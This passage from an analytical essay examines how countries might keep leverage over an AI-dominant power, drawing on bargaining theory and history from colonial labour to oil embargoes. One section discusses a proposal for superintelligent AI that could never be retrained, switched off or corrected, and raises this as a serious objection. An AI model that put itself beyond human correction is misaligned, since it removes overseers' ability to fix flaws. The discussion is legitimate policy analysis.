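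This calculation leaves out the damage from the war, the reaction of other states, and the option of buying the minerals. To a power with an economy many times larger than today's, $10 billion would be trivial, and a purchase would not frighten other countries. Wanting the minerals is therefore a weak motive for conquest on its own. A dominant power might have stronger reasons if the owner refused to sell, if a rival might get the minerals first, or if it wanted to stop depending on a foreign government's consent, as Trump did in Greenland.

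Easier conquest would be especially dangerous for people living on valuable land. A conqueror that wants workers has a selfish reason to keep them alive and reasonably healthy. In much of North America and Australia, settlers mainly wanted the land, and they drove away or killed many of its inhabitants. An automated power would not need the inhabitants' labour, so it would lack that selfish reason to keep them alive, though it might still treat them far better than those settlers did.

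### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, with about 12,000 warheads between them. A state that could destroy several of the dominant power's cities in retaliation for an attack would have the strongest means of resistance. The threat works without market share or popular support, as long as some weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Several nuclear states hide missiles in submarines or on mobile launchers for this reason.

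A threat to use nuclear weapons is believable only when a government has little left to lose. Nobody would expect a state to start a nuclear war, and probably be destroyed in it, over the price of medicines or access to an AI model. North Korea has around 50 warheads by outside estimates. No country has invaded it since it acquired them, but it remains poor and under heavy sanctions. The weapons protect its government much more than they benefit its 26 million people.

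A dominant power would have to destroy nearly every weapon before launch and intercept almost all of the rest to remove the threat. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear missiles, and each missile's chance of being destroyed or intercepted doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each missile before launch | Chance of intercepting each survivor | Chance that none reaches its target |
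|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0% | 37% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. In reality the chances are not independent. Missing one submarine could leave a dozen or more missiles intact, while a flaw in the command system could disable them all. The attacker could not test its plan and would have to rely on its own estimates.

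Experts disagree about whether AI will make such an attack practical. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles had already made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could analyse the sensor data faster and design better defences. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even very capable AI would struggle to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, and that states could respond with decoys and other countermeasures. Their case is persuasive for the next few years, but less so for a power whose research and industry had moved decades ahead of everyone else's, because other states' countermeasures would have to improve as quickly. A state that feared losing its deterrent could build more weapons or prepare to launch them on warning, but this would make an accidental war more likely.

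Rivals might prefer to act before any power became dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any competitor that seems close to decisive superiority. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The threat is credible at present because data centres are so exposed to attack.

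However, a threat to sabotage AI is harder to use than a nuclear deterrent. An invasion is easy to recognise, but a rival may not know how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough, so it could strike too early or too late. Even successful sabotage might delay the laboratory by only months. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could also start the war that both sides wanted to avoid. Once a power was dominant, it could spread its computers over many protected sites and use its AI to defend them. Attacks would then take more resources and be less likely to work.

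Most people live in countries without nuclear weapons of their own. More than thirty governments rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise would not protect them if the United States were the power they feared, and they would have to ask another nuclear state to risk its cities for them.

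## Can leverage that will fade be turned into lasting protection?

The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines may have leverage over the leading AI power for some years, but it will shrink as that power learns to make them itself. They could use it now to bargain for lasting protection, such as guaranteed access to AI or respect for their borders. Any such bargain faces the commitment problem, because it is hard to trust a promise that the leading power will later have the ability and the motive to break.

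### Why the promise may not last

The political scientist James Fearon used this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. Suppose a rising state and a declining one have to divide something worth 100 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but only 10 per cent in the second.

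Fighting now is worth 110 on average to the declining state (60 per cent of 200, minus 10) and 70 to the rising one. Both would do better by splitting the prize 60–40 in each period, which would give them 120 and 80. But in the second period the declining state could expect to gain nothing from a war, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the promised 60. The most the rising state can offer in advance is all of the first period's 100, which is less than 110, so the declining state fights.

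Neither state in this example misjudges the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to the years before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. A chip supplier could reason the same way and impose an export ban while the ban would still do damage.

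The example also suggests that a country with fading leverage should prefer to receive benefits in advance, in a form that its partner cannot easily take back. If the declining state's chance of winning now were 50 per cent, fighting would be worth only 90, and the rising state could settle the dispute by handing over 90 at once. Another remedy Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give up some of the sources of its new strength. European states once did something similar when they let rivals make matching territorial gains.

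The problem gets worse when the weaker country makes the payment. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models states bargaining over territory, where each concession makes the receiver stronger in the next round. The stronger state asks for a little at a time, never enough to be worth a war. The weaker state nearly or completely disappears if small gains change the military balance a great deal, but the two reach a stable division if those gains change it only slightly. Taiwan's promise to invest in American chip production looks like a concession of this kind.

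*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes the same problem inside countries. In the model, a rich elite holds power and a poor majority can sometimes threaten revolution. Suppose the elite can pay each poor person up to $10 a year, and a revolution would bring them $5 a year after the destruction it caused. The elite will pay only in years when the threat arises. If that is one year in ten, the payments average $1 a year, and the poor would gain more from a revolution. The elite can prevent it by giving them the vote, because voters can set taxes every year. If the threat arises in three years out of four, the payments average $7.50 a year, and the poor can rely on them without the vote.

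Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of revolution was the main reason Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national output in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. They suggest that Germany, which had the best-organised socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state because its elite faced a more constant threat. Historians have other explanations, including changing values and competition within the elite, and the two economists accept that these contributed.

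Foreign populations under an AI-dominant power would be like the poor in this model after the threat of revolution had permanently ended. Nobody proposes giving them votes in the dominant power's elections. Even the vote protects people only if the elite cannot take it back, which the model simply assumes.

### Treaty guarantees

A treaty is the simplest way to record a promise, and the United States made hundreds of them with Native American nations. According to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, the colonising powers first signed treaties because they were too weak to defeat these nations. After 1812 settlers began to outnumber Native Americans, and treaties were used to acquire Native land, often through fraud and duress. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, also attributes the terms to the balance of power. In 1871 Congress stopped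 recognising tribes as nations it could make treaties with, but agreed to honour about 368 existing treaties, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*.

It did not always do so. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land back. Other treaties eventually did more good. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that agreements from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to up to half the salmon catch there.

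The treaties that worked did so because American courts would rule against their own government, sometimes after a century. Foreign states would usually have to rely on weaker institutions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The US government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China's courts are not independent of its ruling party, so a treaty with a dominant China would be even harder to enforce.

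### Computing sites in exchange for AI access

Leicht's preferred strategy for middle powers is to let American companies build data centres on their land in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the host should ask for any model on sale in the United States to also go on sale in the host country. No deal contained such a guarantee when he gave the interview, during the Fable shutdown of June 2026.

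Leicht would rather see hosts sign contracts with companies than with the American government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a deal. After Britain and the United States agreed on a Technology Prosperity Deal in 2025, American negotiators brought up Britain's food safety standards. A company that had spent billions on a foreign site would have a reason to lobby Washington to leave its contracts alone. He thinks the United States would also find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for.

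The guarantee would cover less than it seems to. Leicht points out that the Fable shutdown would not have breached it, since Americans lost access too. It also would not cover models that only the American government and selected companies can use. He thinks hosts would also have to meet American security standards and cut some ties with China to get access to those models.

Breaking the deal would also become less damaging over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If one host had 2 per cent of a company's computing power, and the company doubled its total every year, it could replace the lost capacity in about eleven days. Such a host might still win an exemption from a trade restriction, but it could hardly deter a government determined to cut it off.

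### An allied frontier model

A country with its own frontier model would not need anyone's promise of access. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a coalition of middle powers could build one for about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced AI chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
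| Payments to limit opposition from voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers for the early work | 25 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| American AI systems to help with programming | 3 |

The middle powers would start far behind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which also recommends joint development, found that the United States had 14 times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and concludes that no coalition could match them. Leicht answers that the project could spend less because it would not have to serve billions of customers at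 first.

The coalition would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and Washington could forbid the sale. Leicht suggests that the members counter by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia would then have its own reason to lobby for the sales. The members would be using their fading leverage to get something they could keep, which is the right response to a commitment problem. But if the project failed, they would have nothing left to bargain with. Even if it succeeded, Leicht says, a frontier model would help "for about three months" before the coalition needed a better one.

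Members would also have trouble committing to one another, because Washington could offer one of them, such as Britain, new data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left. Leicht therefore proposes that governments pay in at the start and lose their money if they withdraw. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price. But he expects none of this to happen, because no finance ministry would take the risk.

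### Shares in AI companies

Governments could also buy shares in the leading AI companies. Davidson suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars once these companies go public, and ask for guaranteed access in return. Shares have an advantage over most promises because a country can pay for them today and receive dividends long after its factories have stopped giving it leverage.

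Small holdings bring income but little control. Chatham House calls Google's 2014 purchase of the British AI company DeepMind, for over $500 million, a cautionary tale for middle powers. Britain kept many of the researchers and their offices, but an American company gained control of the technology.

The dominant power's own citizens would hold the same shares, often through their pensions, so a government that cut dividends for everyone would anger its own voters. But it could single out foreigners. In 2022 the United States, the EU and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. That was a response to an invasion, and most governments could expect better treatment while they stayed on good terms with the dominant power. Because their protection would depend on those good terms, shares are a better safeguard against poverty than against political pressure.

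### AI that refuses to subdue other countries

Davidson's plan for middle powers, which Forethought published in 2026, has two stages. In the first, they would keep as much economic and military weight as they could during the transition. They would host data centres, buy shares, and use American AI so widely that companies could not afford to lose them as customers. They would also build factories and robots, support American foreign policy, and keep any nuclear deterrent they had. Davidson thinks this stage might be enough on its own, since most of the factories and skilled workers that make AI useful are outside the United States.

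Later in this stage, they might demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the computers running American AI if Washington withdrew access to it. This is close to Fearon's remedy of giving up a source of strength, and it could work for as long as the switches worked. But the United States would have strong reason to disable the switches or secretly build data centres elsewhere. Its government would also have to accept that a foreign state or a hacker could destroy some of the country's most valuable property.

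If the United States still seemed likely to dominate, the middle powers would move on to the other stage, using their remaining leverage to insist that its superintelligent AI be designed to refuse to help attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. Davidson argues, hopefully, that Washington would lose little by agreeing, since conquering its allies is not an important goal. In return, other countries would cooperate and not attack its data centres.

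He also gives two serious objections. One is that the promise would bind only if the United States government could never retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb its data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which Americans might well consider insane. If the AI turned out to have a dangerous flaw, nobody could correct it.

The other objection is that the protection would be hard to verify. Foreign inspectors could perhaps check how a company had trained the AI, but they would also need to know that no group of people and other AI systems could overpower it afterwards. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He therefore expects a gradual transfer of control, with no clear point after which people could no longer reverse it. During that time the middle powers would not know whether they were protected.

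The rule would be hard to write. It would presumably forbid invading Greenland, but whether it would forbid tariffs meant to make Denmark sell the island is less clear. Davidson's more modest proposals seem more practical. He wants middle powers to press for published rules on how the American government's AI behaves, and for military AI that obeys international law. A government could later change such rules, but other countries might notice and have time to react.

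### Why suppliers need one another, and a rival buyer

All these bargains go better if suppliers negotiate together, but each supplier has a reason to make a separate deal. Suppose two countries make the same part. If both refuse to sell until the dominant power grants a concession, each gains 20. If only one refuses, it gains nothing and the other gains 30 from the extra orders. If both sell, each gains 5. Each country gains more by selling, whatever the other does, so both may sell and end up with 5.

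Copper exporters had this difficulty in the 1970s. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) announced export cuts of 10 and then 15 per cent, but prices stayed low. The four countries needed the income, and producers elsewhere kept selling.

Another difficulty is that suppliers of different inputs would each like the other to risk retaliation. Chipmaking stops without Dutch machines or without Japanese photoresist, so a refusal by either country is enough. The blogger guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, argues that ASML alone gives Europe almost no leverage because the United States can retaliate over defence, finance or trade. He proposes that middle powers pool their bottlenecks to demand access to AI before they spend $500 billion on a model. If the coalition fell apart, they would at least have found out before spending that money. He acknowledges that Washington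 could get its members to leave one by one, as it could with Leicht's project.

Suppliers could also ask for more if a rival AI power wanted the same goods. Suppose the United States would give up to 100 for a year's supply of chipmaking machines and China would give up to 80. The United States would have to offer at least 80, in money or access to AI. If China could not buy, a supplier that refused the US offer would sell nothing, so it might have to accept little more than its costs.

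Davidson considers this the middle powers' only real alternative to depending on American goodwill. They would have to be willing to sell chips and machines to China if Washington denied them AI, which he admits their politicians are nowhere near considering. American export rules can also cover ASML's machines, which makes the threat weaker than it looks. Countries that rely on American troops for their defence would find it even harder to make the threat believable. If China led instead, its suppliers could turn to the United States as the second buyer.

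Countries benefited from such rivalries during the Cold War. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which financed much of it. Countries lost this advantage when the rivalry ended. Zaire had been an American ally against Soviet influence in Africa for decades, but Congress cut off most aid to its government in 1990. Its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, had been corrupt and brutal throughout, and Washington no longer needed to overlook it.

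An AI-dominant power would have no such rival, so suppliers would have to complete their bargains before it became dominant. Some might try to keep the race going by helping whichever side was behind. Davidson warns that a world with several strong powers is more likely to have wars and to rush dangerous technology, so prolonging the race could do the suppliers more harm than good.

### Countries with nothing to offer

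Haiti, Malawi, Bangladesh and most other poor countries have nothing to trade under these plans. They make no advanced chips or chipmaking machines, have too little reliable electricity for large data centres, and could contribute almost nothing to an allied model. Malawi's annual output is worth less than 1 per cent of Nvidia. Some poor countries have minerals or military sites that could win them separate deals, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has more to sell than most. Bangladesh, with 170 million people, mainly exports clothing, an industry that depends on cheap labour.

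These countries could benefit from bargains that others made. If the rule against subduing other countries applied to everyone, it would protect Haiti as well as Japan. But if Washington offered a rule that protected only its allies, Japan would have little reason to insist on one that also covered Haiti.

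## Are these dependencies comparable to the old dependence on labour?

Haiti and Malawi have almost nothing that an AI-dominant power would need, but past empires badly wanted their people's work. In the 1780s enslaved people in Haiti, then a French colony, grew much of Europe's sugar and coffee. In the twentieth century the mines of southern Africa recruited men from Malawi, then called Nyasaland. Even the poorest countries had people who could work, but only some countries have copper, chip factories or nuclear weapons. The table applies the four-part test to labour and to what an AI-dominant power might still want from abroad.

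| Dependency | Would the power need it? | Could its holders withhold it? | How hard is it to replace or seize? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, under past empires | Yes, every day | Yes, if workers had food and organisation | Slow to replace in large numbers, but rulers could often use force | Millions of people |
| Minerals | Yes, any that it lacks at home | Yes, through export bans or blockades | New mines take years; automation makes seizure easier | Governments, sometimes protesters |
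| Bases, cables and sea routes | Some of them | Yes, if the power accepts a refusal | Another site will often do; small territories are easy to seize | Host governments |
| Advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Yes, during the transition | Yes, through export licences | Perhaps five to ten years to replace, less with AI's help | A few companies and their governments |
| Other factories and data centres | Useful while industry at home expands | Yes, but another country may take the business | Months to years | Companies and governments |
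| Customers and trade | Useful, seldom essential | Yes, usually at greater cost to themselves | State spending and home production can take their place | Companies and consumers |
| Data | Mainly data about things found only abroad | New data sometimes, old data hardly ever | Existing copies, simulation and users at home can replace most of it | Billions of people, plus hospitals and governments |
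| Recognition and legitimacy | Wanted more than needed | Yes | The power can win over governments one at a time | Governments and residents |
| Absence of resistance | Yes, wherever it keeps something valuable | Yes, at great risk | Machines make guarding cheaper; nuclear weapons are much harder to overcome | Residents, armed groups and nuclear-armed governments |

Apart from labour, hardly anything in the table is both badly needed and widely held. Losing chips or minerals could hurt as much as a strike, but few people control them. Billions of people produce data, but one person stopping hardly affects a company. This is because a buyer can usually get something common from somebody else. Labour was an exception because employers needed so much of it at once. The railway in French West Africa could easily replace one fireman but could not find 17,000 new railwaymen.

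Resistance is a partial exception, since ordinary people can take part in it. But attacking a mine guarded by armed robots could get them killed, whereas going on strike mainly puts their wages at risk.

### What was distinctive about labour

Labour is harder to seize than raw materials because it can't be separated from the person who does it. An army that captures a tonne of copper can use all of it, but if it captures an engine driver, it has to feed and guard him, and he may still drive badly. Enslaved people worked slowly, broke tools and ran away. Their owners needed guards to stop them, and had to keep the guards loyal.

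Employers also need work every day and can store little of it. Stockpiling coal before the British miners' strike of 1984–85 helped Margaret Thatcher's government win, but a railway can't stockpile train journeys. A rail strike therefore hurts within hours, while a ban on mineral exports may do little harm until the buyer's reserves run out.

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that workers' leverage depended on the kind of work they did as well as the amount. Coal miners worked underground, out of their managers' sight, and their coal travelled along a few railway lines that other workers could block. In Mitchell's view, this helped workers in Europe and North America win votes and welfare. Oil needed fewer workers, who were easier to supervise, and a company could redirect a tanker if one port closed. If he is right, the shift from coal to oil reduced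 workers' leverage long before AI.

Working for a foreign ruler could also teach people skills to use against him. Ahmed Ben Bella served in the French army, which decorated him for bravery in Italy in 1944. Ten years later he helped start the war for Algerian independence. People don't learn such skills by living above a copper deposit. Chip engineers learn rare skills, but there are far fewer of them than there were colonial soldiers. The British Indian Army alone had about 2.5 million men by 1945.

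### Settlers who wanted land

Some colonists had little use for local workers, so their colonies show what could happen to people whom a stronger power did not need. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) describes a "logic of elimination" in these colonies, where settlers tried to dissolve native societies and build their own on the land. Wolfe counts forced assimilation as a form of elimination. He argues that elimination sometimes became genocide but that the two are different.

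The American South before the Civil War allows a direct comparison, because planters wanted one population's land and another's labour. Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, cites the removal of some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws to make room for white settlers and cotton. Slaveholders then brought in hundreds of thousands of Black people to work the land. They preserved them "carefully—albeit not kindly", because they were valuable property. The enslaved population grew from 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, although the country had stopped importing slaves in 1808.

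Planters' need for workers gave them a reason to keep enslaved people alive, but it gave those people very little leverage, because an owner could whip or sell anyone who refused to work.

Settlers also had some choice about whose labour they needed. According to Wolfe, they generally tried to make native people work for them but soon gave up in most industries. Many native workers died of imported diseases, and the survivors could escape to friends nearby. Settlers also saw a risk in depending on people they were trying to remove. The founder of New Orleans suggested exchanging local Native Americans for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean. He reasoned that the Native Americans could hardly escape from an island, and that the Africans in Louisiana would be too afraid of the surrounding tribes to run away. Queensland's sugar planters shipped in Pacific Islanders to avoid relying on Aboriginal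 people. Even capable local workers could therefore be replaced by people who were less able to escape.

On the cattle stations of northern Australia, by contrast, white workers were scarce, so owners relied on Aboriginal stockmen, who could remain on their own land but received rations and very low pay. In August 1966 about 200 Gurindji stockmen and their families walked off Wave Hill, a station run by the British company Vestey. They wanted better wages and soon asked for the land itself. With support from trade unions and campaigners in the cities, they stayed away for nearly nine years. In 1975 the government gave them a lease on about 3,200 square kilometres, and the next year Parliament passed a land rights law for the Northern Territory.

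Other Aboriginal stockmen did less well. In 1966 Australia's industrial commission ordered equal pay for them from December 1968. Many owners responded by dismissing workers and using fences, motorbikes and helicopters instead, and families who had lived on the stations for generations had to leave. They had been able to stay only while their labour was cheap. The Gurindji kept their place on the land because they had won a legal right to it, and Australian politicians and voters had supported that right for reasons that had little to do with needing stockmen.

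### Oil producers

Oil states offer a test of whether a resource can replace labour as a source of leverage. Iran tried to use its oil this way in 1951. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, majority-owned by the British government, had been paying Iran less in royalties than it paid Britain in tax. In March Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the industry, and in April Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister. Iran had the world's largest refinery, at Abadan, and Britain relied heavily on Iranian oil.

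The company withdrew its British staff and threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the other large oil companies joined its boycott. According to Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize* (1991), Iran's output fell from 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. Over the same period, world output rose by about 2.1 million barrels a day, more than three times Iran's loss. In August 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow Mosaddegh. Western companies took over production the next year and agreed to give Iran half the profits. This was better than its old terms, but Saudi Arabia had won a similar share in 1950 without a confrontation. The money strengthened the Shah, whom Iranians could not vote out.

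The Arab producers were in a much stronger position in October 1973, when Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria. They cut oil output, stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, and demanded that Israel withdraw from the land it had captured in 1967. By Yergin's figures, Arab output fell by about 5 million barrels a day at the worst point, and other producers could add only about 600,000. The official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel at the start of October to $11.65 in January.

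The embargo made the producers very rich but achieved only part of its political aim. Japan and the European Community called on Israel to withdraw, and Washington put more effort into peace talks. But Israel still held most of the captured land when the Arab governments lifted their embargo on the United States in March 1974. Importing countries then built up stocks, used less oil and found more elsewhere. The share of the world's oil supplied by members of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985.

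American officials had also considered seizing Arab oilfields. A 1975 study for Congress, *Oil Fields as Military Objectives*, warned that saboteurs could wreck the installations, that the Soviet Union might intervene, and that Washington might have to draft American civilians to run the fields. The producers' oil was safer partly because the United States would have needed so many of its own people to take and use it. Broad automation would remove that obstacle, so even countries that had never supplied the dominant power with workers would lose some protection.

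Rulers decided on the embargo and received the oil revenue, which in Saudi Arabia rose from about $4 billion in 1973 to over $22 billion in 1974. Countries varied greatly in how much of such wealth reached residents. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of two autocracies by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

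The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two rulers, because Oman was already exporting oil in 1971 and Equatorial Guinea produced little until the 1990s. But Equatorial Guinea's figure was still terrible in 2010, after some fifteen years of oil wealth. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Sultan Qaboos's oil industry did not need healthy children, but he had reason to buy loyalty because he had taken power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country.

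Iranian oil workers later had more leverage over the Shah than Mosaddegh had over Britain. They went on strike in the autumn of 1978, exports stopped by the end of December, and the Shah left the country three weeks later. The workers had this leverage, even though most Iranians had never controlled the oil, because they could stop pumping it. They would not have that power over an automated oilfield. Their victory was short-lived, because the new Islamic government soon broke up their independent councils.

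### Labour without protection in the Congo

Being needed did not by itself protect workers in the Congo Free State, a huge territory that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his personal property from 1885 to 1908. In the 1890s, bicycle and car tyres created a large market for rubber, which came from wild vines in the Congo's forests. Machines could not collect it, and there were far too few Europeans to do the work, so the trade depended on Congolese labour.

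Officials and private companies set each village a rubber quota and held women hostage until the men met it. Soldiers shot people whose villages fell short. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted their cartridges, so the soldiers cut off hands, sometimes from living people. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild estimates that the population fell by half, or about 10 million people, through violence, hunger, disease and a lower birth rate. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and other historians consider any total a guess.

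The rubber collectors failed the second part of the four-part test. Some fled and others fought, but they worked far apart in the forest, had little stored food, and knew that soldiers might kill their families. Leopold also needed his army's ordinary soldiers, who were mostly African. Several large groups of them mutinied, but enough stayed loyal for him to keep control.

Rubber collectors in Leopold's Congo had less value to their rulers than enslaved people had to American planters. A planter could sell a slave or the slave's children, so he lost money if they died. Leopold's agents earned bonuses on rubber but didn't own the collectors, so they had no such loss to fear. Hochschild adds that Leopold wanted to collect as much rubber as possible before new plantations elsewhere lowered the price. A ruler who expects to need people for only a few more years has less reason to preserve their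 health. An AI-dominant power might be in the same position during a transition to broad automation if it still needed miners but expected robots to replace them soon.

Greater need for workers can encourage coercion, as the economist Evsey Domar explained in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Suppose a worker produces $10 worth of goods a day, and forcing him to work costs $3 a day in food and guards. If workers are plentiful and accept $2, an employer has no reason to use force. If workers become scarce and competition pushes the wage up to $8, force would save the employer $5 a day. Scarcity therefore increases both what workers might win and what their ruler gains by coercing them. After the plague killed much of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, English labourers eventually got higher wages, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants to their estates.

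Outsiders helped the Congolese more than King Leopold's dependence on their labour did. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory out of the Congo and carried mostly guns and ammunition back. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. He helped build an international campaign, which used missionaries' photographs and a British consul's report, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. The worst abuses declined, though forced labour continued. The campaign depended on evidence getting out and on voters and governments that could put pressure on the king. An AI-dominant power with tighter control over communications might keep such evidence from getting out and ignore pressure from voters and governments.

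### Does automation remove people's main protection?

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people produce taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. A state that expects to tax its workers builds schools, roads and courts. If machines earned most of the income, that investment would no longer pay, much as the rulers of some oil states gain little from educating their citizens. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse". They expect it to be stronger than the oil curse, because AI would keep improving and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Oil states also have a long-term reason to develop their people's skills, since the oil will run out.

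*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone seeks power. In this account, people influence governments and economies deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary, as in Sharp's theory. Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI, and those that hold back lose ground. People might stay prosperous for a while and still lose their influence. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land or energy, because machines would make more profitable use of both. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the protection of being necessary "because we have never seen its absence".

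*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), an essay that its author calls fairly speculative, applies this reasoning to relations between states. Countries that rely on trade have a reason to maintain common rules. If one country became far more productive than the rest, it would gain less from trading with them and have less reason to keep those rules. The essay says that other countries would lose their comparative advantages, which is too strong, since even the farmers who sold food to the robots' owners kept one. But the argument requires only that the gains from trade be small, as they were in that example.

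These writers mostly discuss a state's own citizens, and foreigners would start in a weaker position. Drago and Laine point out that governments would struggle to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and that rich countries would have less reason to admit immigrants once they no longer needed workers. They fear a global caste system based on country of birth. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht warns that even if Europeans were better off than today, they might be unable to resist American demands for land, resources or bases. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks laws, elections and the threat of strikes could formally survive but have little effect.

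One objection to this view is that enslaved Americans and Congolese rubber collectors had almost no protection even though their labour was needed. Automation therefore cannot take much leverage from people in their position, though it could take away their rulers' reason to keep them alive. Most countries today also do not owe their independence to a great power's need for their workers. Malawi is safe from American or Chinese conquest mainly because conquest would be expensive and bring little gain, and because most governments consider it unlawful. The most dangerous change for Malawi might be the automation of the dominant power's army.

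The need for workers was also only one of the reasons elites shared power, according to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026). Governments wanted large, willing armies, and many European states extended the vote around major wars. As wealth became easier to move abroad, the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax it. Employers did need educated workers, but a factory owner might have waited decades to benefit from a new school. On this evidence, labour's bargaining power explains less of the growth of democracy than Drago and Laine suggest.

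But having several causes does not make democracy safer if automation removes most of them. Automation would replace soldiers as well as workers, and it could widen the gap between rich and poor. For these reasons, von Knebel also concludes that it seriously threatens democracy. Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson in their explanation of the British reforms, he doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites made concessions. His evidence is that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence about strikes or mutinies, which need no private guns.

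In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out conflict. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would not organise against their loss of influence. He expects movements and countermovements to form well before AI reaches its full power, because people act on what they think is coming. The result could be an upheaval he calls a "social singularity". This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it is less reassuring for foreigners, who would have to organise in time and then influence a government they did not elect. A boycott and a coup defeated Mosaddegh's movement even though it was large and popular.

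Trade, resources and deterrence could replace some of the leverage that labour provided, but mainly for governments. OPEC's members obtained a great deal of money from much stronger countries. The middle powers could also gain something while the United States needs them to beat China, as Forethought argues it does. Citizens of these countries would benefit to the extent that they could influence their own governments, and automation might reduce that influence too. If it did, a Saudi or Norwegian citizen's share of a future bargain would depend on institutions that already exist.

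### Facts that would settle the disagreement

The two views differ first on whether good institutions can last in a state that does not need its people's labour. Norway is the best evidence that they can. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. However, Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil. It still taxes its workers for much of the rest, and it still needs people to staff its army, schools and oil rigs. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, but it too employs millions of people, many of them foreign. Neither country shows how a state would behave if it could do without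 workers, because no state has ever been able to.

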